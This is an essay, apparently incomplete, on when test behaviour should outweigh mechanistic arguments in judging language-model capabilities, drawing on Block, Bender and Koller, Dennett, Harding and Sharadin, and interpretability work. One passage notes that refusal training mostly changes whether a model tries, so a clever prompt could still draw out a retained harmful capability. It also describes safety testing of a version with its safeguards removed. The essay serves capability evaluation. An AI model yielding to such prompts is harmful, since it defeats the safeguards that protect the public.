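# When behavioural evidence should override mechanistic understanding in judging what AI models can do

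## What counts as a capability, and the two kinds of evidence for one

In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper argued in *The Atlantic* that large language models are not smart in any recognisably human sense, because they write by guessing which word is likely to come next. He was reasoning from how the models work. The Argument's 2026 column *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* responded with an example of what one of them had done on its writer's computer. A video game that Claude, a commercial language model, was helping to modify had crashed, and Claude found the screenshot of the error message, worked out the cause and repaired the code while the writer did other work.

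A large language model is a program that continues whatever text it receives. People use such programs to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so it is important to know what a particular model can do. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, chooses safeguards for each new model partly by judging whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical or biological weapons. Two kinds of evidence can inform such judgments. *Behavioural evidence* comes from a model's outputs, and includes test scores, completed tasks and trials in which people work with the model. *Mechanistic evidence* concerns how the model produces those outputs. When the two conflict, an evaluator needs to know exactly what each is evidence of to decide which to believe.

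### How a language model is made

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which breaks into "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before training. The model itself is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A further step turns the scores into probabilities. To write, the program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the list, and runs the function again on the longer list.

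Training sets the function's parameters (also called weights), which number from millions to over a trillion and start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, developers gather a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens, and adjust the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that really came next. The quantity to maximise, as it appears in the textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, is

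$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th token of the text, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model takes into account, and $\Theta$ stands for the parameters. No term in the formula stands for truth, usefulness or obedience to instructions.

The result is a base model, which behaves like a text predictor. The columnist at The Argument typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, and the model continued the sentence with invented text about a president who resigned under fire. On web pages, the text after a question is often not an answer. GPT-2 is small, old and, as the columnist admits, very weak, so a large base model would probably look better than this example suggests.

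Developers then train the same parameters further. In instruction tuning, they use pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to train the language model. For mathematics and programming, developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several complete answers to a problem and a checking program rewards the right ones and penalises the wrong ones.

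"Next-token predictor" is a good description of the first of these stages but a poor one of the finished system. Reinforcement learning rewards a whole answer, rather than checking each token against a text, and adjusts the parameters to make the token choices that earned the reward more likely. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that these later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so they are not a detachable filter. Developers also usually place the model inside a larger program that lets it search, run code and read the results. Lin's example, GeneGPT, connects a language model to genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

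One reader of the column disagreed, replying that models at every stage of production are next-token predictors, that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that almost all the information is in the base model anyway. The reader is right about how models produce output, and Lin agrees that each call to a deployed model still predicts a next token. Their disagreement is largely about whether models "just" predict the next token. Van Duijn and colleagues consider it an open question whether abilities come mostly from pretraining or from what comes after it.

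Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, approach that word through Play-Doh, a wallpaper cleaner that became a toy after children played with it and its maker reworked it for play. In their view, WD-40 remains a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its maker never redesigned it for that. Language models are like Play-Doh because post-training reworks them for new uses. This argument is about what to call the models, which evaluators don't need to settle. The paper's other example bears more directly on capability. It compares a model trained on baseball questions with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict next tokens, so that description can't explain why the baseball model can list no-hitters from the 1970s but can't say how to whisk an egg. Because the description fits models with and without an ability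 equally well, its likelihood ratio (how much more probable the evidence is if the model has the capability than if it lacks it) is about 1.

### Three things "we know how it works" can mean

People who appeal to mechanism may have any of three things in mind, and these deserve different amounts of trust.

A *claim from the training objective* is a conclusion about what a model can or cannot do, drawn from what its developers trained it to do. Harper's argument has this form, and so does Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's better-known argument that a system cannot learn meaning from linguistic form alone. Such a claim needs one premise stating the objective and another stating that the objective limits what a model can learn while being trained to meet it. The first is usually easy to establish, so whether the claim holds depends almost entirely on the second. Lin accepts the first premise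 for current models but denies that it implies any limit on the deployed system.

Reasoning from the objective can also favour capability. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) starts from the fact that writing a document token by token is statistically equivalent to generating the whole document. This is the chain rule of probability,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

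and it means that a perfect predictor of next tokens would also be a perfect imitator of whole documents. The paper goes on to show that if some procedure can tell a model's next $k$ tokens from real text, then the model's next-token loss, the measure of its prediction error, can still fall. Low enough loss therefore brings coherence over longer stretches. Whether training got any particular model to that point is a separate matter, on which the theorem is silent.

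An *architectural limit* is a theorem or derivation about what a given network design can compute or learn, and it applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. For example, a model can read only a fixed number of tokens at once, its context window, and its weights do not change while people use it, so the bare model cannot recall a conversation that has dropped out of the window. A chat product built on that model may still recall the conversation, because software around the model stores notes and pastes the relevant ones back into the window. Similarly, a limit that assumes a single pass through the network need not apply to a model that uses chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before its answer and can then read back. Anyone who cites an architectural limit against a test result should first check that the tested system meets the limit's assumptions.

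*Measured internals* are findings from inside a trained model. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations, record the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and sometimes alter them. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate the options with a psychological test in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is away, and the question is where he will look for it.

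- A behavioural test scores the model's answer.
- A probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations, can reveal whether the model encodes where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is.
- An intervention shifts the encoded belief from blue to green. If the model then answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the encoded belief probably plays a causal part in the answer.

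Probes by themselves can mislead. A powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of detecting what the model has encoded, and a model may encode information that it never uses. Interventions can test whether the model uses the information, but they require access to the weights, which confines most of this research to small models and narrow tasks.

Only measurements of internals come from examining the model whose capability is in question. Claims based on the training objective or on architectural limits cover every model trained or designed in a certain way, so they can be used to judge models that nobody has tested or even built. But if the claim is that no model of a certain kind can do something, a single model of that kind that does it refutes the claim.

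### What it takes to have a capability

A test score is not a capability either. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from a naive procedure: choose a task, set the model up somehow, run it once, then credit it with the ability if it succeeds and deny it the ability if it fails. They show what is wrong with this through an imagined man named Kevin, who claims he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

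Kevin might guess right about a single vase, so having the ability requires *reliability*, which means succeeding across a range of cases. Harding and Sharadin also imagine a program that picks every token at random. The program has a tiny chance of producing any correct answer a language model has given, but nobody would credit the program with the ability. How reliable a model must be depends on what is at stake, and for a harmful capability even one success may be cause for concern.

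Kevin might also get a vase wrong because the room is dark. His *competence*, or underlying ability, is unchanged, but his *performance*, what he manages on this occasion, is worse. A failed test therefore does not prove that an ability is missing. A language model's performance depends heavily on the wording of the prompt, the presence of worked examples, room to write out a chain of thought, and even how the text is divided into tokens. *Elicitation* means using prompting, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning to bring out the best performance a model can give. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on biology in 2026, it ran the automated tests on several snapshots from training and on a version without safeguards against harmful requests, then reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's ceiling.

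Kevin might also get every vase right and still be unable to spot a forgery. He might have seen these vases before, with their labels, and remember them. The equivalent in model testing is *contamination*, which occurs when the training data contains test questions or their answers. Or he might sort the vases by wear, and in this batch the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. That is a *shortcut*, a rule that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. In both cases Kevin lacks what Harding and Sharadin call *non-coincidence*. Contamination is hard to rule out because pretraining covers so much of the web, and one remedy is to keep the questions private. For one of its biology tests, Anthropic used a thousand unpublished sequences for the shell of a virus, supplied by the company Dyno Therapeutics.

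Harding and Sharadin's definition is meant to satisfy all of these requirements. Roughly, a model has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". More exactly, a model is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the tasks that represent X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. Background conditions are everything about the set-up apart from the task, such as the prompt, the tools and the rule for sampling tokens. Because the definition requires only *some* set of conditions, it includes competence that most prompts fail to bring out. The clause about explanation excludes coincidental success. Without it, a model would count as having almost any ability if its prompt contained the answers.

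Harding and Sharadin put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not want to credit models with intentions. They replace trying with a test that needs only inputs and outputs. An output counts as directed at X if it changes when the tester alters the input in ways that matter to X, and stays the same when the tester alters it in ways that do not.

Suppose a tester asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. To check whether the model is adding, the tester can change 23 to 24, which should change the answer to 58, or ask for "the sum of 23 and 34", which should leave it at 57. A model that passes many such checks is best described as adding. Now suppose the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question. The answer to 23 + 34 is still correct, but it stays at 57 when 23 becomes 24, so the model is not adding. It is better described as repeating the number in the instruction,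 and the tester can check this by changing that number and seeing whether the answer changes to match. Finally, suppose the prompt instructs the model to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to output 57. Writing "plus" instead of the plus sign should make no difference if a model is adding, but here it will probably change the answer.

The test checks whether the model is trying to do the task, so a wrong output can pass. A model whose answers were always one too high, 58 to the original question, 59 after the change to 24, and so on, would count as trying to add and failing. An evaluator who follows the full method runs many tasks under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the perturbation test, and measures the success rate among the rest. If few remain, the verdict is shaky, and Harding and Sharadin suggest that success conditions on the model's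 internal states may then be more appropriate.

When developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, they mostly change how often it tries to fulfil them. If the model would still succeed when a clever prompt gets it to try, it has kept the capability, and a test that records only refusals won't detect it.

A claim about capability also depends on whose capability is meant. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core function and count tools as background conditions, whereas Lin wants evaluators to assess the deployed system as a whole. Either choice is workable, but a limit on the bare network does not contradict a high score from a network with tools, because the two results concern different things. What users can do with a model can also differ from what the model can do alone. Lin describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher on diagnostic reasoning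 than doctors working with conventional resources, while doctors who had access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than that group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Harding and Sharadin concede that their test cannot separate two abilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions. They suspect that "genuine" understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together may be such a pair. Telling those apart would require looking inside the model. In principle, I don't expect this limit to matter much to an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do, because abilities that always produce the same behaviour also have the same effects, but it matters more in practice.

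No evaluator tests a model under all conditions, and two abilities that produce the same outputs on every prompt tried so far may still produce different outputs on the next one.

### What it means for behaviour to override mechanism

Behavioural evidence overrides mechanistic evidence when we judge a capability by the behaviour even though a claim about mechanism suggests the opposite. In the dispute between Harper and the column, that would mean concluding that Claude can debug a modified game, even though the fact that it guesses words was supposed to rule that out. We would still accept most of the claim about mechanism, including that Claude produces one token at a time, and reject only the inference that it therefore can't debug the game.

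Behavioural evidence has to be strong to justify an override, though. One repaired game is a single success in one set-up, and by Harding and Sharadin's standard it establishes little until someone repeats it across many different crashes, including some whose solutions are nowhere on the web. Behaviour can also override a mechanistic argument that a model will succeed. If the model keeps failing after serious attempts to elicit success, we should conclude that it lacks the capability.

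## The case for judging by mechanism

People who would judge a model by its mechanism argue that the right behaviour can come from the wrong process. The standard illustration is an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He used it to refute a definition of intelligence that counts a system as intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever people type to it. By "intelligence" he meant being able to think or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

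### A machine that looks up every reply

Suppose a judge may converse with the machine for an hour. People can type only finitely many different conversations in that time. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records the list on tape. When the judge types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a recorded conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. It continues until the hour is up.

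The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compares it to a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know his method, we can no longer infer anything about his intelligence from his games. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He excluded only processing as simple as his machine's, and accepted that Martians with mental processes very different from ours could be intelligent.

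The tape would have to be absurdly long. Block works with a figure of $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words and about a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That reply is fair for his purpose, but an evaluator has a real model to judge and needs to know whether it could work this way.

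Block's argument also doesn't dispute the machine's capabilities. He grants that it has the capacity to give sensible replies, unlike a two-way radio, which gives them only because someone at the other end hears the questions. It can also hold an hour's conversation by Harding and Sharadin's definition, because it succeeds reliably and its replies change when the judge's sentences change in ways that matter. An evaluator who found out about the tape would have no reason to lower the machine's score.

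The machine's reliance on a tape matters when it gets inputs the tape does not cover. It runs out of replies after an hour, and unless the programmers update the tape, it can only answer questions about last week's news like someone who hasn't heard any. Anyone who had seen the design could predict the one-hour limit, which no one could learn from transcripts of hour-long tests.

Language models are not lookup tables. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that they memorise some of their training text word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in the training data. Block also suggested a machine that is a more realistic worry. It would combine a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words.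 If someone mentioned their father, the program might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him.

The modern version of this worry, which Millière and Buckner attribute to the more sophisticated sceptics, is that language models interpolate, meaning that they handle cases similar enough to their training examples but become unreliable further away. Evaluators can use this claim to decide what to test because it is about where models start to fail.

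### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Block let his machine behave perfectly. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a bolder argument, in which a system with the wrong kind of training eventually gives itself away. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, its *form*. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language:

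$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, the purposes people use expressions for. $M$ contains each pair $(e, i)$ in which the expression $e$ can evoke the intent $i$, and understanding $e$ means recovering $i$ from it. A model trained only on text receives the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn $M$ from any amount of text.

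They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands, taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

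As long as A makes small talk, O may well pass for B, because such messages mostly serve a social function. A then invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how it went. O can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may accept the reply, but only because she reads meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O would now have to connect words to objects and devise something new, and Bender and Koller expect it to fail.

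Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". This is a weak claim about capability because it doesn't specify the test. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a blog analysis of the debate, makes this point and adds that success on any particular test therefore can't refute the claim. The post quotes an online discussion in which Bender wrote that the point was to show what is missing from the octopus's input, rather than when it could fool A. So an evaluator can't conclude from the argument that a given model is unable to advise people about bears, although Bender and Koller did try that question on GPT-2 and got useless answers.

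Bender and Koller are more definite about programming. They consider a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program run, and then has to work out what a program outputs. They regard this as impossible, because the text of a program does not include information on how to execute it. They concede that published code contains unit tests, in which programmers write down what a function should return for a given input, but they think a model could learn from these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. *To Dissect an Octopus* responds that ordinary prediction might be enough, because when a line of code asserts that $f(x)$ equals some value, the way to predict that value is usually to work out $f(x)$.

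This is a serious problem for the argument because it suggests that text can carry a good deal of evidence about things outside text. The argument is also narrower than people sometimes assume. Bender and Koller exempt systems trained on tasks such as reading comprehension, where the data specify how pieces of text relate in meaning, and they allow that records of interaction could supply some of what is missing. Developers now routinely reward models for answers that people prefer and for programs that pass checks, so the premise "trained only on form" fits a base model much better than a finished one.

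Bender and Koller's remarks on translation show that a claim about meaning can differ from a claim about capability. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to compare. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding. Someone who argues that it doesn't can still deny that the system understands, but has to admit that it can translate.

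Philosophers still disagree about how a model's words could have meaning. Some of those in Millière and Buckner's survey think the words inherit their reference from the people who wrote the training text, while others think meaning lies in the relations between concepts, which a model could learn from text. The quality of the translations would be the same on either view.

### Grzankowski's objection to testing from the outside

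In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft reported that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. They treated the model as a black box and gave it new problems in mathematics, coding, law and other fields, with tasks modelled on psychological research. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) calls this method wrongheaded, arguing that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it carries out a process.

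One of his objections is that a test good enough for children may not be good enough for GPT-4. When a child passes a test like the one with Maxi's chocolate, we infer that the child is reasoning about beliefs, partly because we know from biology and brain imaging that children's brains work much like adults'. We have similar, though weaker, grounds when a crow bends a piece of straw to fetch food from a bottle. We have no such background knowledge about a language model, and we know that it was trained on a large part of the internet.

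His other objection is that the model may be a mimic, like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Investigators tested Hans with and without blinkers, with and without a crowd, and with questioners who did or did not know the answer. His success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, because he was reading people's unintended cues. Grzankowski acknowledges that the investigators discovered this by observing more behaviour under better controls. The case therefore supports careful experiments but gives little reason to look inside a model.

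Grzankowski's better example is how GPT-2 Small, a small language model, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went shopping, John gave some milk to". The model correctly continues with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) traced this to a group of components that find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice and output the one that is left. Grzankowski doesn't consider this linguistic competence, because a competent speaker would use the fact that John is doing the giving and that people don't usually give things to themselves.

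That finding also suggests where to look for errors. If the sentence were "When John and Mary went shopping, Mary sat down and John gave some milk to", both names would occur twice and the rule would discard both, though any English speaker would still say "Mary". GPT-2 Small might get it right anyway, since other parts of the model could compensate, but an evaluator who understands the rule would know to test this sentence.

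Looking inside a model can also raise an estimate of what it can do. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on only lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that its activations encoded the state of the board. When they altered the encoded board, the model's predictions changed to suit the new position. Grzankowski cautiously counts this as a real spark of intelligence.

### Equal scores from different computations

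Evaluators can accept the practical part of this case without settling what intelligence is. Suppose one program stores the 8,100 sums of two numbers between 10 and 99, and another adds column by column and carries. Both get full marks on every possible test of two-digit addition, but only the one that carries can work out 123 + 456. More generally, if two systems $f$ and $g$ satisfy

$$f(x) = g(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in T,$$

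where $T$ is the set of test questions, nothing follows about questions outside $T$. An evaluator who could read the two programs would know which one would fail before asking either of them a three-digit question.

Grzankowski describes a bank with two models for deciding on mortgages, neither of which has approved a single Hispanic American applicant. One model uses ethnicity, and the other uses a financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide with being Hispanic American. He argues that the two are morally different, although the bank should shut both down. They would also behave differently if the coincidence ended. The second model could approve some new Hispanic American applicants who lacked the property, while the first would still refuse them all. The bank could not discover this from its records of past decisions.

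This argument does not assume that machines lack understanding. A pocket calculator understands nothing, yet it correctly adds numbers that nobody has typed into it before. An evaluator wants to know what range of questions a system will answer correctly, and that range can be wide even if the system understands nothing.

We can also learn how a model handles new inputs by testing it on them, as we could by asking the three-digit question. Knowing the computation is most valuable where testing is impractical, for example because a situation is too dangerous to stage or too rare to anticipate. Even then, we have to know the actual model's computation. Block's tape and the two mortgage models show that a high score could come from a process that fails on other inputs, which is a good reason to test more widely. But to predict that a particular model will fail at a particular task, an evaluator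 needs something like Wang and colleagues' finding, and then preferably a test of the prediction.

### LeCun's position in 2026

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, now chairs AMI Labs, a company named after the "advanced machine intelligence" he wants to build. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with Google's James Manyika, he bases his scepticism about language models mostly on how they are built and trained. The two discuss three limitations.

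LeCun argues that the physical world contains too much unpredictable detail for models to predict it in full. A model can assign a probability to every possible next word, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. He thinks systems should instead learn abstract representations that leave out what they can't predict. He accepts that this is not much of a problem for language, so his argument implies little about what models can do with text.

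He also argues that intelligent systems need a model of the world that predicts the results of actions, so that they can search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. "There's no search in a pure LLM," he says. The word "pure" matters because LeCun acknowledges that some systems generate many candidate answers and have a separate network choose among them. He no longer counts these as pure language models, and he considers their search very primitive. A model that writes out a chain of thought can also try an approach, notice an error and start again. If such a system produces a plan that works, the lack of search in a pure language model is no reason to deny that the system can plan.

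The remaining limitation is generalisation. Developers can train a model on common questions, but there will always be a long tail of others, and LeCun says a system that seemed smart can suddenly look stupid on those. This is close to the interpolation worry, and it supports the same precaution of testing with unfamiliar questions. But evaluators can't use it to predict which questions a model will fail on, or how often.

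LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain. He told Manyika that this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs, and that scaling up the current approach will not be enough.

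## The case for judging by behaviour

Alan Turing noticed that people who deny that a machine could do something are seldom impressed by an account of how it might, because they tend to feel that any mechanical method is "really rather base". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed judging machines by their answers instead. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

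Turing compared the imitation game to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Suppose a machine has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical one. The examiner can base each question on the last answer, so a machine that only played back a recording would soon fail.

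Turing pointed out that we can't observe other people's thoughts any more than a machine's, and that we rely on a "polite convention" that everyone thinks. He was also willing to admit to his imitation game working machines that engineers had built largely by experiment and couldn't explain. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be mostly ignorant of what went on inside it but able to predict its behaviour to some extent, much as the people who train language models are today.

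### Dennett's chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed choosing how to describe a complicated system by how well the description predicts its behaviour. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) gives the example of someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would trace the electricity through the circuits, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the *design stance*, the player would follow the steps of the program, but Dennett wrote that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to do this. That leaves the *intentional stance*, in which the player assumes that the computer has certain information and wants to win, and predicts that it will make the best move.

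Whether the computer "really" has beliefs makes no difference to the prediction. Dennett added that anyone who objects to the intentional stance is free to refuse it and "accept its checkmates". Dennett (1981) later went further in *True Believers*, arguing that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the fullest sense. An evaluator needs only the earlier, more modest position to justify crediting a model with the ability to add, if doing so predicts its answers to sums it hasn't yet been asked.

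Dennett thought that the right stance depends on the purpose. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring by assuming that it works as designed, but we need physics to predict what it will do when someone pumps it full of liquid helium. Someone who takes the intentional stance can also miss weaknesses in the design, since a player who expects a chess computer to make the best move won't foresee a blunder. Dennett therefore recommended the intentional stance to the computer's opponent, the design stance to someone redesigning it and the physical stance to someone repairing it. An evaluator who asks what a model can do is mostly in the opponent's position.

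### Explaining a success away

People who accept that a model gave the right answers may still argue that those answers aren't evidence of the ability they seem to show, because of how developers trained the model or how it computes. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) analyses arguments of this kind.

A *superfluity* argument is that we already have a full explanation of the behaviour, so we don't need to suppose that the model has the ability. For example, one might argue that a model's apparent assertions are just successful next-token predictions, so we needn't credit it with beliefs. An *exclusion* argument is the stronger claim that the model lacks something the ability requires, so the ability could not explain the behaviour. One example is Bender and Koller's argument that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

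Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for a superfluity argument. Accepting one explanation must mean rejecting the other, and the debunking explanation must be the better one.

The explanation "it predicts the next token" often fails the first condition. A model that correctly continues "2 + 2 =" is doing arithmetic, and one that correctly continues "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is drawing a conclusion. Predicting a broad range of text includes many such tasks, so the fact that a model predicts tokens can't show that it isn't reasoning. Similarly, we don't usually think that an account of someone's neurons shows that they weren't adding. Anyone who thinks a low-level account rules out reasoning in a language model has to explain why it doesn't do so in people.

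Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* illustrates the same point with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a mathematics problem isn't thinking about either. The essay's other example is predicting where a line of text will break. This is next-token prediction in the plainest sense, but nobody could have worked out from the training objective how Claude does it. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves.

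The phrase does no better on the second condition. It fits a wrong answer as well as a right one, just as it fitted both the baseball model and the baking model. If we instead explain a model's success on the story about Maxi's chocolate by saying that the model can keep track of what other people believe, we should expect it to succeed on quite different stories about mistaken beliefs, and if it fails on those, our explanation was wrong. The phrase is more economical, since it explains the output without supposing any further ability, but economy should decide between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good.

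If a model is matching superficial patterns, small changes to the story should throw it off. A defender of the debunking explanation could claim this prediction too, but Grzankowski and colleagues answer that it comes from the pattern-matching hypothesis. A next-token predictor might match superficial patterns, or it might have a general grasp of other people's beliefs. The pattern-matching hypothesis is a much better rival because it conflicts with the model having that grasp, and an evaluator can test it by changing the story. The same goes for the suggestion that a model remembers the answers from its training data.

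Exclusion arguments, which hold that a model lacks a feature that an ability requires, have different weaknesses. It is hard to show that a model lacks the feature. For instance, a model rewarded for answers that people prefer might learn to represent what readers want. Even if the feature is missing, someone still has to show that the ability requires it. Some philosophers hold that only a system with a body can feel pain, but cognitive scientists have not settled whether this is true.

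Grzankowski and colleagues are writing about minds, and they don't reject every debunking argument. They accept that a model's reports of conscious experience are poor evidence of experience, because the training text is full of such reports, which plausibly explain the model's own. They are much more willing to credit models with beliefs and desires, in an undemanding sense of those terms.

It is easier to defend the claim that a model has a capability than the claim that it has a mind. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds at the task when it is "trying", so an explanation of how it succeeds can't make the capability superfluous. An exclusion argument about a capability is in effect a prediction that the model will fail, and reliable success refutes it. Success doesn't settle how broad the capability is, though. A model that passes two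 hundred short stories about mistaken beliefs can certainly handle stories of that kind, but it might not notice a mistaken belief in the middle of a long negotiation.

### Why findings about internals need behaviour

So far, this case only answers bad arguments from mechanism, most of which are made without examining a particular model. Measurements of a model's internals are better evidence, but Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers can't interpret even these properly without observing behaviour in varied settings.

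Researchers have tried to find a model's beliefs by training a probe on its activations for true and false statements. If the probe sorts new statements correctly, they may conclude that the model represents truth. But the probe might have picked up something else that correlates with the labels, such as whether experts widely believe the statement. One early probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed when other researchers tried it on negated ones. Later probes worked better on negated statements.

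Friedman and Duede's main worry is that even a probe that perfectly detects a state in a model's activations can't by itself show whether the model believes something or only *accepts* it. Philosophers use "accept" to mean treating something as good enough to act on. A barrister may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and reason consistently from that, without believing it. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. To tell which of them the barrister has, we would need to see what she does outside court. Similarly, researchers would have to change the evidence and the stakes and see what the model does.

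Friedman and Duede took this argument from neuroscience. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues complained that neuroscientists had come to treat behaviour as an afterthought while perfecting tools for recording and manipulating neurons. They wanted researchers to study behaviour carefully first in most cases, to learn what the neurons might be doing. They borrowed the vision scientist David Marr's comparison of trying to understand perception by studying neurons to trying to understand flight by studying feathers.

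Their most striking evidence is an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied a simulated microprocessor as neuroscientists study a brain. While the chip ran three classic video games, they disabled transistors, recorded activity and looked for patterns in the data. Engineers know exactly how such a chip works, so the results could be checked, and none of the techniques came close to recovering its basic organisation. This should worry anyone who thinks that complete access to a language model's weights will be enough to understand it, because Jonas and Kording had complete access to the chip. The test was limited, though, because they treated ten seconds of activity with nobody playing as the chip's "behaviour". Krakauer and colleagues think an engineer would do better to begin with the game and study how the score and the objects on the screen respond to the joystick.

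Work on animals is more encouraging. Some fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field that they generate. For years researchers studied these fish by distorting the field across the whole body. They then tracked how the fish caught prey, and realised from this that prey distort only a small part of the field and that the fish treat wider distortions as signals from other fish. When the researchers imitated prey instead, they discovered a filtering system in the hindbrain that they had missed.

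Barn owls and gerbils can both tell where a sound comes from, but their brains use different algorithms and circuits. A researcher who knew only the owl's circuit and failed to find it in a gerbil would be wrong to conclude that gerbils can't locate sounds. Similarly, an evaluator who finds that a language model approaches a problem in a different way from people should be careful not to conclude that the model can't solve it.

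Both papers see value in research on internals. Krakauer and colleagues want behavioural work to provide understanding, while interventions on neurons test causes, and Friedman and Duede expect interpretability to produce useful results. Their argument is strongest for psychological labels such as "belief", and weaker where researchers can independently define what they are looking for, such as the position of the pieces in Othello. Even there, Li and colleagues had to observe the model's moves to find out whether it used the board it encoded.

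### Predicting one answer from another

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested, without looking inside the models, whether the idea of belief helps predict what they do. They gave models three tasks, with 500 cases of each. The first was to judge whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease. The second was to read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a secret enemy among them, and judge whether a certain player was the werewolf. The third was to predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

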